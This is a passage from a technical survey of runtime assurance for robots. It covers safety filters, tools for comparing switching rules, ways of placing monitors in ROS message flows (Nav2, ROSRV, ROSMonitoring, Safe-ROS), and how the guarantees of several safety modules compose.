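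For the robot and the wall, ḣ = −v − va/b, where a is the acceleration. If the developer chooses α(h) = 5h, the condition at 2 m/s becomes a ≤ 10h − 4. The table compares the resulting accelerations in m/s² when the advanced controller asks for +2:

| Distance from the wall | SOTER, Δ = 0.1 s | Simplex filter | Active set invariance filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 m | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| 1.0 m | −4 | +2 | +1 |
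| 0.7 m | −4 | −4 | −2 |
| 0.5 m | −4 | −4 | −4 |

The active set invariance filter intervenes earlier than the Simplex filter here, but more gently. A larger α would delay the intervention.

This filter needs the derivatives of every constraint. They are simple in the example, but with several moving vehicles and more complicated constraints they become tedious and error-prone to derive by hand. The library therefore uses JAX, a Python package from Google that computes exact derivatives of ordinary numerical code and compiles it to run faster. The developer writes h and the dynamics model but not their derivatives.

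The filter cannot enforce the simple constraint d ≥ 0 directly, because the rate at which d changes depends only on the current speed and not on the acceleration, which is what the filter adjusts. The library can keep differentiating the constraint until the acceleration appears, although Ravaioli and colleagues concede that this does not guarantee that the system can always satisfy the resulting constraint. *CBFKIT* (2024), a similar toolbox with ready-made models of wheeled robots, only accepts constraints in which the command appears after one differentiation, so its user would have to write d − v²/2b ≥ 0 from the start.

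A single filter of this kind can enforce many constraints. The library also has a *cascaded* module that passes a command through several modules in sequence, with the most important one last. The last module can change a command that an earlier one approved, so the order alone does not guarantee that the final command satisfies every constraint.

Filters need access to low-level commands such as thrust or acceleration. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) notes that a safety mechanism that can only change waypoints has fewer options. It can switch to another controller or alter the waypoint, and it tends to intervene unnecessarily. Filters are therefore better suited to motion controllers than to the planners that SOTER and ULGEN can also guard.

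### Tests of the filters

Ravaioli and colleagues tested the library on five simulated spacecraft that inspected a sixth. The spacecraft had to avoid each other and the one they were inspecting, slow down as they approached it, and keep their sensors away from the Sun. Each had an advanced controller designed to violate ten constraints and a filter to enforce them. The filters enforced every constraint for the full 2,000 simulated seconds.

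A simulation took 1.43 seconds on average on a laptop processor. With five filters running once per simulated second, that is about 0.14 milliseconds per filter call, including the time spent on the rest of the simulation. This is fast enough for most robots, but the time to allow for a handover depends on the longest calculation, which Ravaioli and colleagues do not report.

Filters written in Python can also control a robot arm. *Safe, Task-Consistent Manipulation with Operational Space Control Barrier Functions* (2025) introduces CBFpy, another JAX-based package. For a seven-joint arm with 21 collision constraints, it could compute about 4,900 torque commands per second on average, or 2,600 when the constraints took the arm's full dynamics into account.

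The spacecraft simulation used the same equations of motion as the filters, so it couldn't show how well the filters work when their model is inaccurate. In *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024), Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues tested the same kind of filter on quadrotors that imitated the motion of spacecraft. In one experiment, the advanced controller steered straight for the other spacecraft, and the filter had to keep the two at least 10 metres apart. Each metre in space was scaled down to about 1.5 centimetres in the laboratory.

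When the filter received only simulated positions, the simulated spacecraft stayed out of the forbidden zone, but the real quadrotor entered it. Dunlap and colleagues then gave the filter the quadrotor's measured position, and both the simulated and the measured positions entered the zone. The filter still kept the spacecraft near the 10-metre boundary and stopped it from continuing towards the centre. The condition h(x) ≥ 0 holds only for the modelled spacecraft unless the filter allows for disturbances, and they suggest a version that does.

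In another experiment, the filter frequently limited the speed of a neural network controller. The spacecraft used less fuel but no longer inspected every point on its target. The network had trained without the filter, so it had not learned to work within those limits.

Hobbs and colleagues report a test in orbit in which a neural network pointed a small satellite's sensor at a target and turned it away when the Sun came too close. They leave the results for the safety filter to future work, so the test is evidence for the neural network but not for runtime assurance.

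### Comparing switching rules with RTAEval

A developer who has several possible switching rules can compare them in RTAEval. The developer writes the rule as a Python function, `RTALogic`, that takes the state of the simulation and chooses the advanced or the safe controller. RTAEval runs the function at every time step and records:

- the time it takes to decide;
- the distance from the forbidden states and from other vehicles;
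- the time to collision if every vehicle stays on its current course;
- the share of time each controller is in charge;
- the number of switches.

Together, these metrics show the main weaknesses of a switching rule. An overly cautious rule gives the advanced controller little time in control, and a rule with no gap between its two boundaries switches very often.

Miller and colleagues tried two rules. SimRTA simulates one future path and switches to the safe controller if that path leads to a collision. ReachRTA calculates a set that contains all the vehicle's possible paths, so it also covers dangers that a single simulation would miss. They ran both rules in three scenarios: a car following another car, aircraft flying in a plane near a building, and aircraft in three dimensions that had to avoid the ground. These are the average times for one decision:

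| Scenario | Vehicles with a decision module | SimRTA | ReachRTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a car | 1 | 0.07 ms | 1.71 ms |
| Following a car | 5 | 0.16 ms | 5.96 ms |
| Avoiding a building | 1 | 4.99 ms | 37.10 ms |
| Avoiding a building | 3 | 11.84 ms | 58.83 ms |
| Avoiding a building | 10 | 49.77 ms | 114.08 ms |
| Avoiding the ground | 1 | 6.08 ms | 47.65 ms |
| Avoiding the ground | 3 | 17.84 ms | 71.11 ms |

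The published table gives one vehicle for both ground-avoidance rows, but the total running times imply that the last row had three.

The simulation moves forward in steps of 50 milliseconds. With three or more aircraft, ReachRTA's average decision took longer than that, so it could not have kept up with real aircraft on the same computer. With ten aircraft, SimRTA met the limit by only about a quarter of a millisecond per decision. The simulator waits for each decision before it moves the vehicles, so a late decision does no harm in the simulation. A developer therefore has to check the decision times as well as the distances before choosing a rule.

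Miller and colleagues compare the two rules only by running time, so their results do not show how much ReachRTA's extra computation improves safety. They name filters such as the active set invariance filter as a possible extension. A good score in RTAEval is also no substitute for meeting SOTER's conditions. The safe controllers in all three scenarios were ordinary feedback controllers, and a simulation of 10 to 40 seconds cannot establish that they keep a vehicle safe whatever safe state it starts in.

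### Which tools are still maintained

The Air Force library has the clearest record of maintenance. *run-time-assurance* on piwheels, a site that builds Python packages for the Raspberry Pi, lists six releases in 2024 and one in 2025, version 1.18.6 on 12 September. According to the changelog in Safety's *Run-time-assurance*, one of the 2024 releases added a record of which constraints caused the filter to intervene. PyPI's *Run Time Assurance* still listed 1.18.6 as the current version in February 2026, so the library remained available, but development had slowed.

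SOTER on ROS appears to be research code that is no longer being developed. In February 2026, Shivakumar and colleagues' repository had 25 commits and no releases. Its setup instructions still use `roscore` and `catkin_make`, so it depends on ROS 1, which lost support in May 2025. A developer who wanted to use it with ROS 2 would have to rewrite the build process and the functions that communicate with ROS.

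According to Yalcinkaya and colleagues, the original SOTER has no publicly available tool. The code for ULGEN and RTAEval is public, but both papers date from 2023, and it is unclear whether anyone still maintains either tool.

A team that starts a ROS 2 project in 2026 can get a fairly recent filter from the Air Force library, but not a maintained version of SOTER's language. The library's package page describes no connection to ROS. The team would have to write the node that receives the advanced controller's commands, runs the filter and passes the result to the motors, and make sure that no command can bypass that node.

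## How a monitor intervenes in a ROS system

A decision module must be able to stop the advanced controller's commands from reaching the motors. In ROS, whether it can depends on where the monitor sits in the flow of messages. Developers of ROS monitoring tools have therefore put monitors between nodes, first for topics, then services and, in November 2026, actions.

### Reporting, blocking and replacing

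A monitor that detects an unsafe message can report it, block it or replace it with a safer one. Nav2, a widely used navigation package for ROS 2, includes one node that reports and one that replaces. According to Nav2's *Collision Monitor*, the Collision Detector publishes a message when a sensor detects something inside a zone around the robot, but doesn't affect the robot's speed. The Collision Monitor uses similar zones but limits the velocity commands.

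ROS robots usually receive their velocity commands on a topic called `cmd_vel`. A reporting monitor listens to this topic from the side, while a monitor that blocks or replaces commands has to stand in the path:

```
Reporting              planner -> cmd_vel -> motors
                                     \-> monitor -> warning

Blocking or replacing  planner -> cmd_vel_raw -> monitor -> cmd_vel -> motors

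Bypass                 joystick -> cmd_vel -> motors
```

Blocking works well for messages that start an action, such as firing a gun. Dropping a velocity command is riskier because some motor drivers keep following the last command they received, so the robot may continue at its old speed. A monitor on `cmd_vel` therefore has to replace the unsafe command. SOTER sends the safe controller's output, and Nav2's Collision Monitor sends a reduced or zero velocity.

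In the example from Nav2's *Using Collision Monitor*, the monitor cuts the robot's speed to 30% if at least four laser points fall inside a box that reaches 60 cm ahead of the robot's reference point, and stops the robot if they fall inside a smaller box that reaches 40 cm ahead. Fixed boxes like these suit only slow robots. A robot that needs 50 cm to stop from 2 m/s would stop with the obstacle 10 cm from its reference point. That point is usually the robot's centre, so the robot would probably have hit the obstacle already. Nav2 also lets developers define boxes that change with the robot's speed.

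### How a node bypasses the monitor

A monitor cannot change or block messages that bypass it. Nav2 requires the Collision Monitor to be the last node before the motors and the one that publishes on `cmd_vel`. In the tutorial's initial set-up, a setting in the launch file makes the velocity smoother, a node that evens out changes in speed, publish directly on `cmd_vel`. The developer has to delete that setting so that the smoother's commands go to the monitor first. If the developer starts the monitor but forgets this step, the robot still drives normally, but the monitor receives no commands to limit.

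Some bypasses are deliberate. A robot that has stopped in front of a wall may need to reverse, but the monitor keeps replacing its commands with zero velocity. In a Robotics Stack Exchange question, *nav2 collision monitor how to recover after stop*, Michael had found no way to recover except to send velocity commands directly to the robot. According to Nav2's *Collision Monitor Node*, the monitor stops publishing zero velocity after a timeout, one second by default, partly so that systems outside Nav2 can move the robot away. A fallback that only stops the robot can fail SOTER's condition P2b, and here the robot recovers without the monitor's protection.

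ROS 2's security tools can stop other nodes from bypassing the monitor. Mayoral-Vilches, White and colleagues (2022) explain in *SROS2* that by default any program can join a ROS 2 system over DDS without proving its identity. With security switched on, each program needs a signed certificate, and a permissions file lists the topics it may publish on. These permissions belong to an enclave, a group of nodes that share the same security files. To protect `cmd_vel`, the developer has to give the monitor its own enclave and allow only that enclave to publish there. If the planner shares the monitor's enclave, it can publish to `cmd_vel` directly and bypass the monitor.

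SROS2 can also generate a policy from the nodes and topics of a running system. This saves a lot of work, but if a bypass is active at the time, the generated policy will permit it.

### ROSRV changes the addresses

*ROSRV* (Huang, Erdogan and colleagues, 2014) describes a framework for ROS 1 that puts monitors between nodes without changing the nodes' code. In ROS 1, a publisher registers its network address with a central program, the Master. A subscriber gets the address from the Master and connects to the publisher directly. ROSRV places another program, RVMaster, in front of the Master. RVMaster gives the subscriber the address of a monitor instead, and the monitor passes on the publisher's messages. A firewall hides the real Master so that nodes cannot bypass RVMaster.

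Huang and colleagues used ROSRV on the LandShark, an unmanned ground vehicle with a paintball gun that could shoot the vehicle itself. To prevent this, the monitor records whether the gun's tilt is in the safe range each time the vehicle reports its joint positions. When a trigger message arrives, the monitor drops it unless the last recorded tilt was safe. The record starts as "unsafe", so the gun cannot fire before the first position report. But the monitor could still let an unsafe shot through if the gun had moved since the last report.

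Rules in ROSRV can also change a message, for example to reduce an acceleration that might tip the vehicle over. A separate access policy specifies which machines may publish on a topic, create a node with a certain name or shut down other nodes. On the LandShark, only the operator's machines could send trigger messages. The policy identifies machines by their IP addresses, so it does not protect against a malicious program on a trusted machine or a forged address.

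Monitoring added a delay of a few milliseconds to messages in a system with just over ten nodes. All the monitors ran in one process, and Huang and colleagues warned that this might not scale to many more nodes. They had not formally verified RVMaster or the monitors it generates.

Ferrando, Cardoso and colleagues point out in *ROSMonitoring* (2020) that the latest version of ROSRV still worked only with a ROS release that had lost support in 2014. ROSRV's design also doesn't carry over to ROS 2, because it places RVMaster in front of the ROS Master, and ROS 2 has no Master.

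### ROSMonitoring changes the topic names

ROSMonitoring redirects messages by renaming topics. In its introductory example, a node called `talker` publishes on the topic `chatter`, and a node called `listener` subscribes to it. The developer names the topic in a configuration file. A generator then writes a monitor in Python and adds a line to the talker's launch file that renames its output to `chatter_mon`. The two nodes no longer share a topic, and the monitor fills the gap:

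1. The talker publishes a message on `chatter_mon`.
2. The monitor converts the message to JSON, a common text format, and sends it to the oracle, a separate program that checks the property.
3. The oracle returns a verdict.
4. If the message satisfies the property, the monitor publishes it on `chatter`. Otherwise, it drops the message.

Because the oracle is separate from the monitor, developers can write properties in whatever formal language they prefer without changing the monitor. The oracle can also change a message before returning it, so ROSMonitoring can replace messages as well as block them. If the developer only wants a log, the generator keeps the original topic names and the monitor only logs messages.

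The developer chooses whether to rename the publisher's topic or the subscriber's, and this affects how easily another node can bypass the monitor. In the example, the publisher's topic is renamed, so a second node that publishes on `chatter` reaches the listener unchecked. If the generator renames the listener's input instead, everything on `chatter` passes through the monitor, and only a node that publishes on `chatter_mon` can avoid it. Renaming the subscriber's topic is therefore safer for motor commands.

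Ferrando and colleagues did this in a simulation of NASA's Curiosity rover, where a human operator sent the movement commands. The oracle rejected speeds above 10 for turns and above 15 for driving straight, limits they chose through testing to keep the rover from rolling over. Blocking is enough for this rover because its software stops the wheels after every movement, as Cardoso, Farrell and colleagues explain in *Heterogeneous Verification of an Autonomous Curiosity Rover* (2020). The rover therefore can't keep driving indefinitely on the previous command when a new one is blocked.

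The exchange with the oracle is the bottleneck. Ferrando and colleagues tested ten nodes, each publishing on its own topic, against a simple property that every message satisfied. At 100 messages per second from each node, the monitor delayed messages by less than a millisecond. At 500, a single monitor made the system almost four times slower, and messages could arrive seconds late. Ten monitors, one for each topic, reduced the overhead to about 9%. At 1,000 messages per second, even ten monitors could not keep up.

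A delay of seconds would exceed the time budget for a handover many times over. If the oracle crashes, the monitor forwards nothing, so a robot whose motor driver holds its last command would keep moving.

### Services and the order of messages

*ROSMonitoring 2.0* (Ghaffari Saadat, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) extended the design to services. The monitor acts as a server to the client and as a client to the real server. It sends each request to the oracle, calls the real server only if the oracle approves, and then has the oracle check the response. Blocking a request prevents the operation, but blocking a response usually only keeps the result from the client, because the server has already done the work.

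Messages on different topics can also reach the monitor out of order, which is a problem for properties that involve several topics. Ghaffari Saadat and colleagues tested this with the battery software of a firefighting drone. Battery status messages often arrived before the readings they were based on, so the oracle reported violations that had not happened. ROSMonitoring 2.0 can prevent these errors by keeping a buffer for each topic or service. It waits until every buffer contains a message and then sends the oldest message to the oracle. With this ordering, the oracle made no mistakes in ten runs.

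Messages can wait in the buffers for a long time. One buffer held requests to change the drone's warning lights, which the software sends only when the battery status changes. After the first request, messages in the other buffers had to wait until the charge fell to 40%, about 60 readings later. At 25 readings per second, the oldest message waited about 2.4 seconds. A real battery takes minutes to discharge that far, so the verdicts would be minutes late.

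Ordering can also halt the system permanently. If the monitor holds a message until a second one arrives, but another node needs the held message before it can send the second, neither message will get through. Ghaffari Saadat and colleagues had to restructure the drone's software to avoid this. They recommend ordering for safety-critical systems in which time is not the main concern, which excludes most collision avoidance.

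The ROS 2 version of ROSMonitoring 2.0 supports services but not message ordering. It can still do more than the ROS 2 monitors that the tool Ogma generates, which only report violations.

### Why dropping a message does not stop an action

ROS 2 builds each action from three services and two topics (Biggs, Perron and Loretz, *Actions*, 2019). The client uses the services to send a goal, request its cancellation and fetch the result. The server publishes feedback and status on the topics. ROSMonitoring 2.0 could intercept all five channels, but it treated them as unrelated and did not track which messages belonged to the same goal.

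Suppose a robot has accepted a goal to drive across a room, and its feedback shows that it is entering a forbidden area. If the monitor drops the feedback message, the client misses a progress report and the robot keeps driving. Dropping the server's acceptance is worse, because the robot drives while the client is still waiting for a response to its request. Dropping the original request would keep the robot still but leave the client without a response.

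Paltrinieri and Ferrando (2026), in *ROSMonitoring in Action*, extended ROSMonitoring to handle these cases. The developer declares an action once, and the generator creates the monitor's connections to all five channels. The monitor keeps a record of accepted goals and responds to a violation in a way that fits the protocol:

| Message that violates the property | What the monitor does | What happens to the task |
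|---|---|---|
| Request to start a goal | Tells the client that the goal was rejected, without contacting the server | It never starts |
| Server's acceptance of a goal | Asks the server to cancel and tells the client that the goal was rejected | It may start, but ends if the server cancels it |
| Feedback or status | Tries to cancel the goal and withholds the message | It ends if the server cancels it |
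| Request for the result | Answers "status unknown" | It continues |
| Result | Tells the client that the goal was aborted | It has already ended |
| Request to cancel | Answers "rejected" without contacting the server | It continues |
| Response to a cancellation request | Asks the server to cancel again and answers "rejected" | It ends if the server cancels it |

The monitor can only request a cancellation. According to Biggs and colleagues, the server may reject the request, and if it accepts, it may first run the developer's clean-up code for that action. The protocol sets no deadline for the cancellation. Rejecting a goal before it starts is therefore much more reliable than cancelling it later. A robot that must stop within a fixed time still needs a monitor on its velocity commands.

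Developers also need to be careful with properties that restrict cancellation, because a badly written one could make the monitor reject an operator's attempt to stop the robot.

### A mobile robot with an arm

Paltrinieri and Ferrando tried the extension on a simulated Husky A200, a wheeled robot, with a Kinova Gen3 Lite arm and a gripper. Nav2 drove the base, and a separate package, MoveIt 2, planned the arm's movements. Nav2 doesn't check whether the arm is in a safe position for driving, and MoveIt 2 doesn't check whether the robot is driving. The monitor connected the two by enforcing three properties, where G means "at every moment":

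- P1: G(nav_request ⇒ arm_stowed ∨ arm_carry). The robot may start driving only if its arm is folded away or in a compact carrying position.
- P2: G(arm_request ⇒ ¬navigation_active). The arm may not start a new movement while the robot is driving.
- P3: G(gripper_open_request ⇒ ¬navigation_active). The gripper may not start to open while the robot is driving.

In one scenario, the robot set off on a five-metre drive with its arm folded and then received a request to extend the arm. The monitor rejected the request and the robot drove on, whereas without the monitor the arm moved during the drive. In another scenario, the robot had carried a box for two metres when it received a request to open the gripper. The robot dropped the box when the monitor was absent but held on to it when the monitor was running. Neither scenario required changes to Nav2, MoveIt 2 or the robot's controllers.

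These tests show that the monitor can enforce P2 and P3. They do not test whether it enforces P1, because the arm was in a permitted position both times the robot set off.

The properties also leave a gap, because they apply only when a new request arrives. Suppose the robot receives a request to extend its arm while it is standing still. P2 allows the request because the robot is not driving. If a navigation request then arrives before the arm has left its folded position, P1 allows it because the arm still counts as folded. The robot then drives off while its arm extends, although it has satisfied all three properties. Another rule that blocks navigation during an arm movement would close this gap.

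Paltrinieri and Ferrando note that an action can be safe when it starts and become unsafe later, and they plan to work on monitors that predict such violations. In one of their examples, driving is dangerous even though no action is running, because the robot has finished grasping a fixed handle but has not let go.

### The cost of monitoring actions

To measure the overhead, Paltrinieri and Ferrando used an action that takes almost no time. The server calculates the beginning of the Fibonacci sequence and publishes the growing sequence as feedback. They varied the number of client-server pairs and the number of goals for each pair from 1 to 20, and the length of the sequence from 2 to 20. They ran each of the resulting 7,600 conditions five times with the monitor and five times without it. The oracle approved every message without checking a property.

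Runs took a median of 6.52 times as long with the monitor. With a single client-server pair, each action took roughly 5 to 8 milliseconds longer, and this delay did not grow as the pair handled more goals. In the largest condition, 400 goals took 0.88 seconds without the monitor and 8.77 seconds with it, or about 2 and 22 milliseconds per goal.

The slowdown is large because the task is short. If monitoring added 8 milliseconds to a 20-second drive, the drive would take only 0.04% longer. The delay could exceed 8 milliseconds on a real robot, however, because the monitor sends every feedback and status message to the oracle and waits for a verdict, and a long drive can produce many more of these messages than a short calculation. Across all conditions, the median overhead per action rose from 5.45 milliseconds for the shortest sequences to 16.80 milliseconds for the longest.

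For safety, how long one dangerous request or feedback message waits for a verdict matters more than the total overhead. All of a monitor's channels take turns using one connection to the oracle, so a burst of feedback from one task could delay the cancellation of another. The benchmark could not detect this because it ran its goals one at a time. Its results support using the monitor for occasional decisions, such as whether a robot may start driving, but they do not show that it can react within a fixed time.

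### Safe-ROS and the 5 cm rule

*Safe-ROS* (November 2025) describes a monitor that replaces velocity commands. Its developers built the prototype for an AgileX Scout Mini, a four-wheeled robot that inspects nuclear sites. The advanced controller is `move_base`, ROS 1's standard navigation software, which plans the route and drives the robot. The safety system enforces one requirement, that the robot must stop immediately if it detects an obstacle within 5 cm.

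The stop command passes through three programs:

1. A Java program reads the lidar, a laser distance sensor. If the shortest distance in a scan is below 5 cm, it gives the safety agent the belief `too_close`.
2. The agent has a single plan. When it receives this belief, it sends a stop signal and then adds the belief `stopped`.
3. A Python node called `cmd_vel_interceptor` normally forwards the commands from `move_base` to the motors. After a stop signal, it sends zero velocity instead.

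In the simulation, the robot had to visit three points in a nuclear waste store and return to its starting position. The safety system stopped it so often that the developers adjusted `move_base` to plan safer paths, but the system still stopped the robot several more times. In the laboratory, the robot drove among cones and barrels. The developers moved some away from their mapped positions before the mission and others while the robot was driving. The robot stopped every time it detected an obstacle within the limit.

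These tests show that the three programs work together and that `move_base` brings the robot too close to obstacles. But the developers do not report the number of trials, the robot's speed or how far from the obstacles it stopped, so the safety margin is unclear.

A 5 cm threshold leaves very little room to stop. A robot that brakes at 4 m/s² can stop within 5 cm only if it is moving at 0.63 m/s or less and brakes at once. If the scan, the three programs and the messages between them take a tenth of a second, the highest safe speed falls to about 0.35 m/s. The lidar also measures distance from itself, not from the robot's edge. Unless the Java program corrects for this, an obstacle could touch the robot before the measured distance falls below 5 cm.

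### What the Safe-ROS proofs cover

The developers verified the agent with AJPF, a model checker that explores all possible executions of an agent program. They proved this property:

G(B(too_close) → F B(stopped))

B means "the agent believes", and F means "eventually", so whenever the agent believes that it is too close to an obstacle, it will eventually believe that it has stopped.

"Eventually" sets no deadline. The original requirement is that the robot stop immediately, but AJPF cannot express explicit time limits, so an agent that took an hour to react would satisfy the property. The developers acknowledge this and leave real-time verification to future work.

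The property also concerns the agent's beliefs rather than the robot's motion. The agent adds the belief `stopped` itself, immediately after sending the stop signal, so it would hold that belief even if the signal were lost and the robot kept moving. In effect, AJPF checked only that the agent finishes its two-step plan.

Even that result depends on the simulated environment that supplied the agent's beliefs during the check. The published excerpt of the environment's code adds `stopped` at random but never adds `too_close`. Unless the complete code adds it elsewhere, the agent never believed it was too close, and the property was trivially true because its condition never arose.

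In a separate proof for the interceptor, the developers modeled the Python node in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Dafny proved that when a velocity command arrives, the model outputs zero if a stop is in force and otherwise forwards the command unchanged. This rules out a mistake in the basic logic, but nobody proved that the Python code matches the model. The model also represents a velocity command as three whole numbers, whereas the real message has six decimal numbers, three for linear motion and three for rotation.

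After a stop signal, the Dafny model sends zero velocity only when the next command arrives from `move_base`. If `move_base` froze just after sending a command to drive forward, no new command would arrive, and a motor driver that holds its last command would keep the robot moving. A safer interceptor would send a zero-velocity command as soon as it received the stop signal and keep repeating that command.

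The model and the description of the real node also differ on how a stop ends. In the model, a stop lasts until a message cancels it, and any ROS 1 node could send that message. According to the description, normal driving resumes when no new stop signals arrive. If the agent crashed or the lidar stopped sending scans, the interceptor would therefore let `move_base` drive the robot without supervision. An expiring lease on permission to drive would prevent this.

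The navigation software and the safety system share a computer and a lidar, so one fault can disable both. But the safety agent runs outside ROS and is written in a different programming language, which reduces the chance that the same software bug affects both. The developers describe the shared hardware as a compromise for the prototype and say that a final version should ideally use separate computers and redundant sensors.

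Monitoring could close some of the gap between the proofs and the robot. Cardoso and colleagues used AJPF and Dafny for their simulated Curiosity rover, and turned assumptions from the Dafny model into a ROSMonitoring property. During the mission, the monitor checked that wind and radiation readings fitted the model. A similar monitor for the Scout Mini could raise an alarm if the measured speed showed that the robot was still moving a set time after a stop signal.

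In a nuclear store, a robot that stops on time could still come to rest next to a radiation source or block the only way out. The interceptor would also block any command to back away for as long as the obstacle stayed within 5 cm. The developers admit that a simple hardware cut-off could enforce the current rule, but they chose a programmable agent because they eventually want the robot to respond in more complicated ways, such as returning to a door. That would require a safe controller that can steer past obstacles, and a proof about the robot's motion as well as the agent's beliefs.

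## Combining several modules in one robot

The Scout Mini's safety system enforces a single rule, and *Safe-ROS* acknowledges that it can show little about the whole robot's safety without guarantees for combinations of components. Most robots need several rules at once. The patrol drone has to avoid buildings and land before its battery runs out, and a separate RTA module enforces each requirement. The modules affect one another because one module's output is often another's input, and two modules may command opposite movements.

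### SOTER's composition theorem

Desai and colleagues call a set of RTA modules composable if it meets two conditions:

- *Disjoint nodes.* Each advanced controller, safe controller and decision module belongs to only one RTA module.
- *Disjoint outputs.* No two modules publish on the same topic.

There is no condition on inputs, so several modules may read the same topic, and one may read what another publishes. Theorem 4.1 states that if the modules M₀, …, Mₙ are composable and each is well-formed, the whole system satisfies

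φ⁰_Inv ∧ φ¹_Inv ∧ … ∧ φⁿ_Inv

where φⁱ_Inv is the invariant that Theorem 3.1 establishes for module Mᵢ. In other words, every module keeps its own guarantee when the others join it.

The proof works because composition only restricts a module's environment. Suppose the proof for module A allows any value to appear on A's input topics at any time. If a developer then connects module B, which publishes on one of those topics, the topic carries only the values that B produces, and A's proof already covers them. Connecting B therefore cannot break A's guarantee, and the same argument shows that A cannot break B's guarantee.

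This argument fails if the modules' outputs aren't disjoint. If B could also publish on A's output topic, A's safe controller might send a brake command and B might overwrite it a few milliseconds later. A's proof doesn't cover this case because it describes what the robot does when A's safe controller commands that topic.

Each module must also be well-formed whatever inputs it receives. Desai and colleagues mention this only in a short note, where they say they define every module for a "completely non-deterministic context".

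In SOTER's formal model, steps take no time, so a new module cannot delay an existing one. But on a real computer, the nine nodes of three modules compete for processor time, so a developer who adds a module should recalculate the time budgets of the others.

### Is the drone's motion control safe under any plan?

Desai and colleagues divide obstacle avoidance between two modules. The planner module guarantees that no plan runs through an obstacle, and the motion-control module guarantees that the drone follows the plan closely and avoids collisions. They then use Theorem 4.1 to conclude that the whole drone is safe.

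Theorem 4.1 requires motion control to be safe under any plan, including one that leads through a building. But the safe controller, which Desai and colleagues generated with FaSTrack, keeps the drone within 31 centimetres of its plan, so it would fly the drone into the wall if given such a plan. The module therefore violates P2a unless the plan is safe, and the theorem does not apply to the module as it stands.

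A developer could fix this in three ways:

- *Make the safe controller independent of the plan.* It could brake and hover, for example. Motion control would then be safe under any plan, and the planner module would no longer be necessary to prevent collisions. It would only help the drone make progress.
- *Change what motion control guarantees.* The module could promise only to keep the drone within 31 centimetres of any plan that the drone is physically able to fly. If the planner module kept every plan further than that from obstacles, the two guarantees together would rule out a collision. But the safe controller would then have to take over whenever the drone might stray too far from its plan, even in open space.
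- *Prove motion control safe on the assumption that the plan is safe*, and prove separately that the planner always delivers a safe plan. This keeps the module as it is, but Theorem 4.1 has no rule for combining the two proofs.

The battery module, which sits between the planner and motion control, has a similar gap. Until the switch, it needs no assumptions about the other modules, because its test allows for the most energy any command could use.

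After the switch, however, the drone lands only if motion control follows the safe controller's landing plan. A motion controller that hovered in one place would never hit a building, so it would satisfy its own collision invariant while the battery ran down. The battery guarantee therefore depends on motion control landing the drone within the energy reserved for landing. The planner module's collision check doesn't cover the landing plan, because that plan joins the chain after the planner module.

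Theorem 4.1 does not apply if two modules command the same motors. Suppose the battery module and the motion-control module both published on `controlAction`. When the battery was low and a wall was near, one safe controller would command a descent and the other braking. A topic in SOTER's model holds one value, so each new message would replace the last and the drone might alternate between the two manoeuvres. The developer can avoid this by connecting the modules in series, as on the patrol drone, or by writing one safe controller that handles both dangers.

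### Contracts between components

In Phan and colleagues' Component-Based Simplex Architecture, each component has a contract that states what it guarantees if its surroundings meet certain assumptions. To enforce the contract, the component's decision module switches to the safe controller if the advanced controller might break the guarantee during the next decision period. Every component may end up on its safe controller at the same time, so the safe controllers together must be enough to keep the whole system safe.

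The components can run at different rates. Phan and colleagues define a multi-rate component as a tuple (x, u, y, S) of state variables, inputs, outputs and a list of functions, each with its own update period. Every period is a whole number of ticks of a global clock. Components that run at the same tick do so in a fixed order, and a value sent back through a feedback loop arrives one tick late. SOTER's model does not specify the order of components that run at the same time.

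To combine contracts, Phan and colleagues use an assume-guarantee rule:

```
⟨p⟩     M₁        [s₁]  ⟨q⟩
⟨true⟩  M₂        [s₂]  ⟨p⟩
----------------------------
⟨true⟩  M₁ ‖ M₂   [s₁]  ⟨q⟩
```

The top line means that if p holds at the start of an update period of s₁ ticks, component M₁ keeps q true until the period ends. The next line means that M₂ keeps p true without assuming anything. The conclusion is that the two components together keep q true.

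On the patrol drone, M₁ would be motion control and M₂ the planner. Property q would be the absence of collisions, and p would be that the plan keeps a safe distance from every obstacle. The planner may not assume anything about motion control in return. This prevents a circular argument in which each module is safe only because the other is.

### When a rover has to turn back

Contracts can force two modules to switch together. For example, suppose a rover leaves its charging station with 100 units of charge and uses at most 3 units per decision period. Its mission planner sends it to a series of targets and must order it back before its charge runs out. Its navigation component drives it along the way.

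Assume first that the return trip never costs more than the outward trip, and ignore the cost of turning around. If the rover has spent F units at a decision and continues, it may have spent F + 3 by the next one, and it may then need another F + 3 to get home. The planner must therefore turn it back once

100 − F ≤ 3 + (F + 3)

which means F ≥ 47. A rover that turns at exactly 47 has 53 units left and gets home with 6. A rover that has spent 46.9 units at a check continues, may turn only at 49.9, and gets home with 0.2.

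If the navigation component keeps using its advanced controller, the route home takes 20% more energy. After turning at 47, the rover needs 56.4 units but has only 53. It stops about 94% of the way home, even though its mission planner switched when it should have.

The planner could allow for the longer route by turning the rover back at about 42 units. But that requires a proof that the route never takes more than 20% extra, and nobody has proved anything about the advanced controller. The navigation component's safe controller has such a proven limit, so navigation has to switch to it when the mission planner orders the rover home. Phan and colleagues call this coordinated switching.

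In their contracts, navigation makes a conditional promise: *if* the mission planner is using its safe controller, the return trip stays within the energy limit. While the rover is heading for a target, the condition is false and navigation may drive however it likes. When the planner switches, the condition becomes true, and only navigation's safe controller can keep the promise. Two of the four possible combinations of controllers are therefore useful:

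| Mission planner | Navigation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced (next target) | Advanced | Normal operation, safe until the planner's energy limit |
| Advanced (next target) | Safe (retraces the path) | The rover drives back instead of visiting the target |
| Safe (return to station) | Advanced | The rover may run out of energy on the way |
| Safe (return to station) | Safe (retraces the path) | The rover gets home |

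Phan and colleagues connect the planner's decision module directly to the navigation decision module, and the planner always runs first, so navigation is notified of the switch within the same tick. On a ROS robot, the message could arrive late. If navigation continued outward for one more decision period, the rover could use another 3 units going out and 3 coming back, so the planner would have to turn it back at 44 units instead of 47. Navigation must also keep using its safe controller until the planner returns to normal operation, even if navigation's own test would allow an earlier return.

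SOTER doesn't support coordinated switching, in which a switch in one module requires a switch in another. Desai and colleagues describe this problem and leave it to future work. SOTER's decision modules don't publish on any topic, so other modules cannot read their mode. A developer could have the planner's safe controller include a "returning home" flag in its messages and write the navigation module's switching test to check it. The test would run only once per decision period, so the energy reserve would have to cover the delay before navigation switches.

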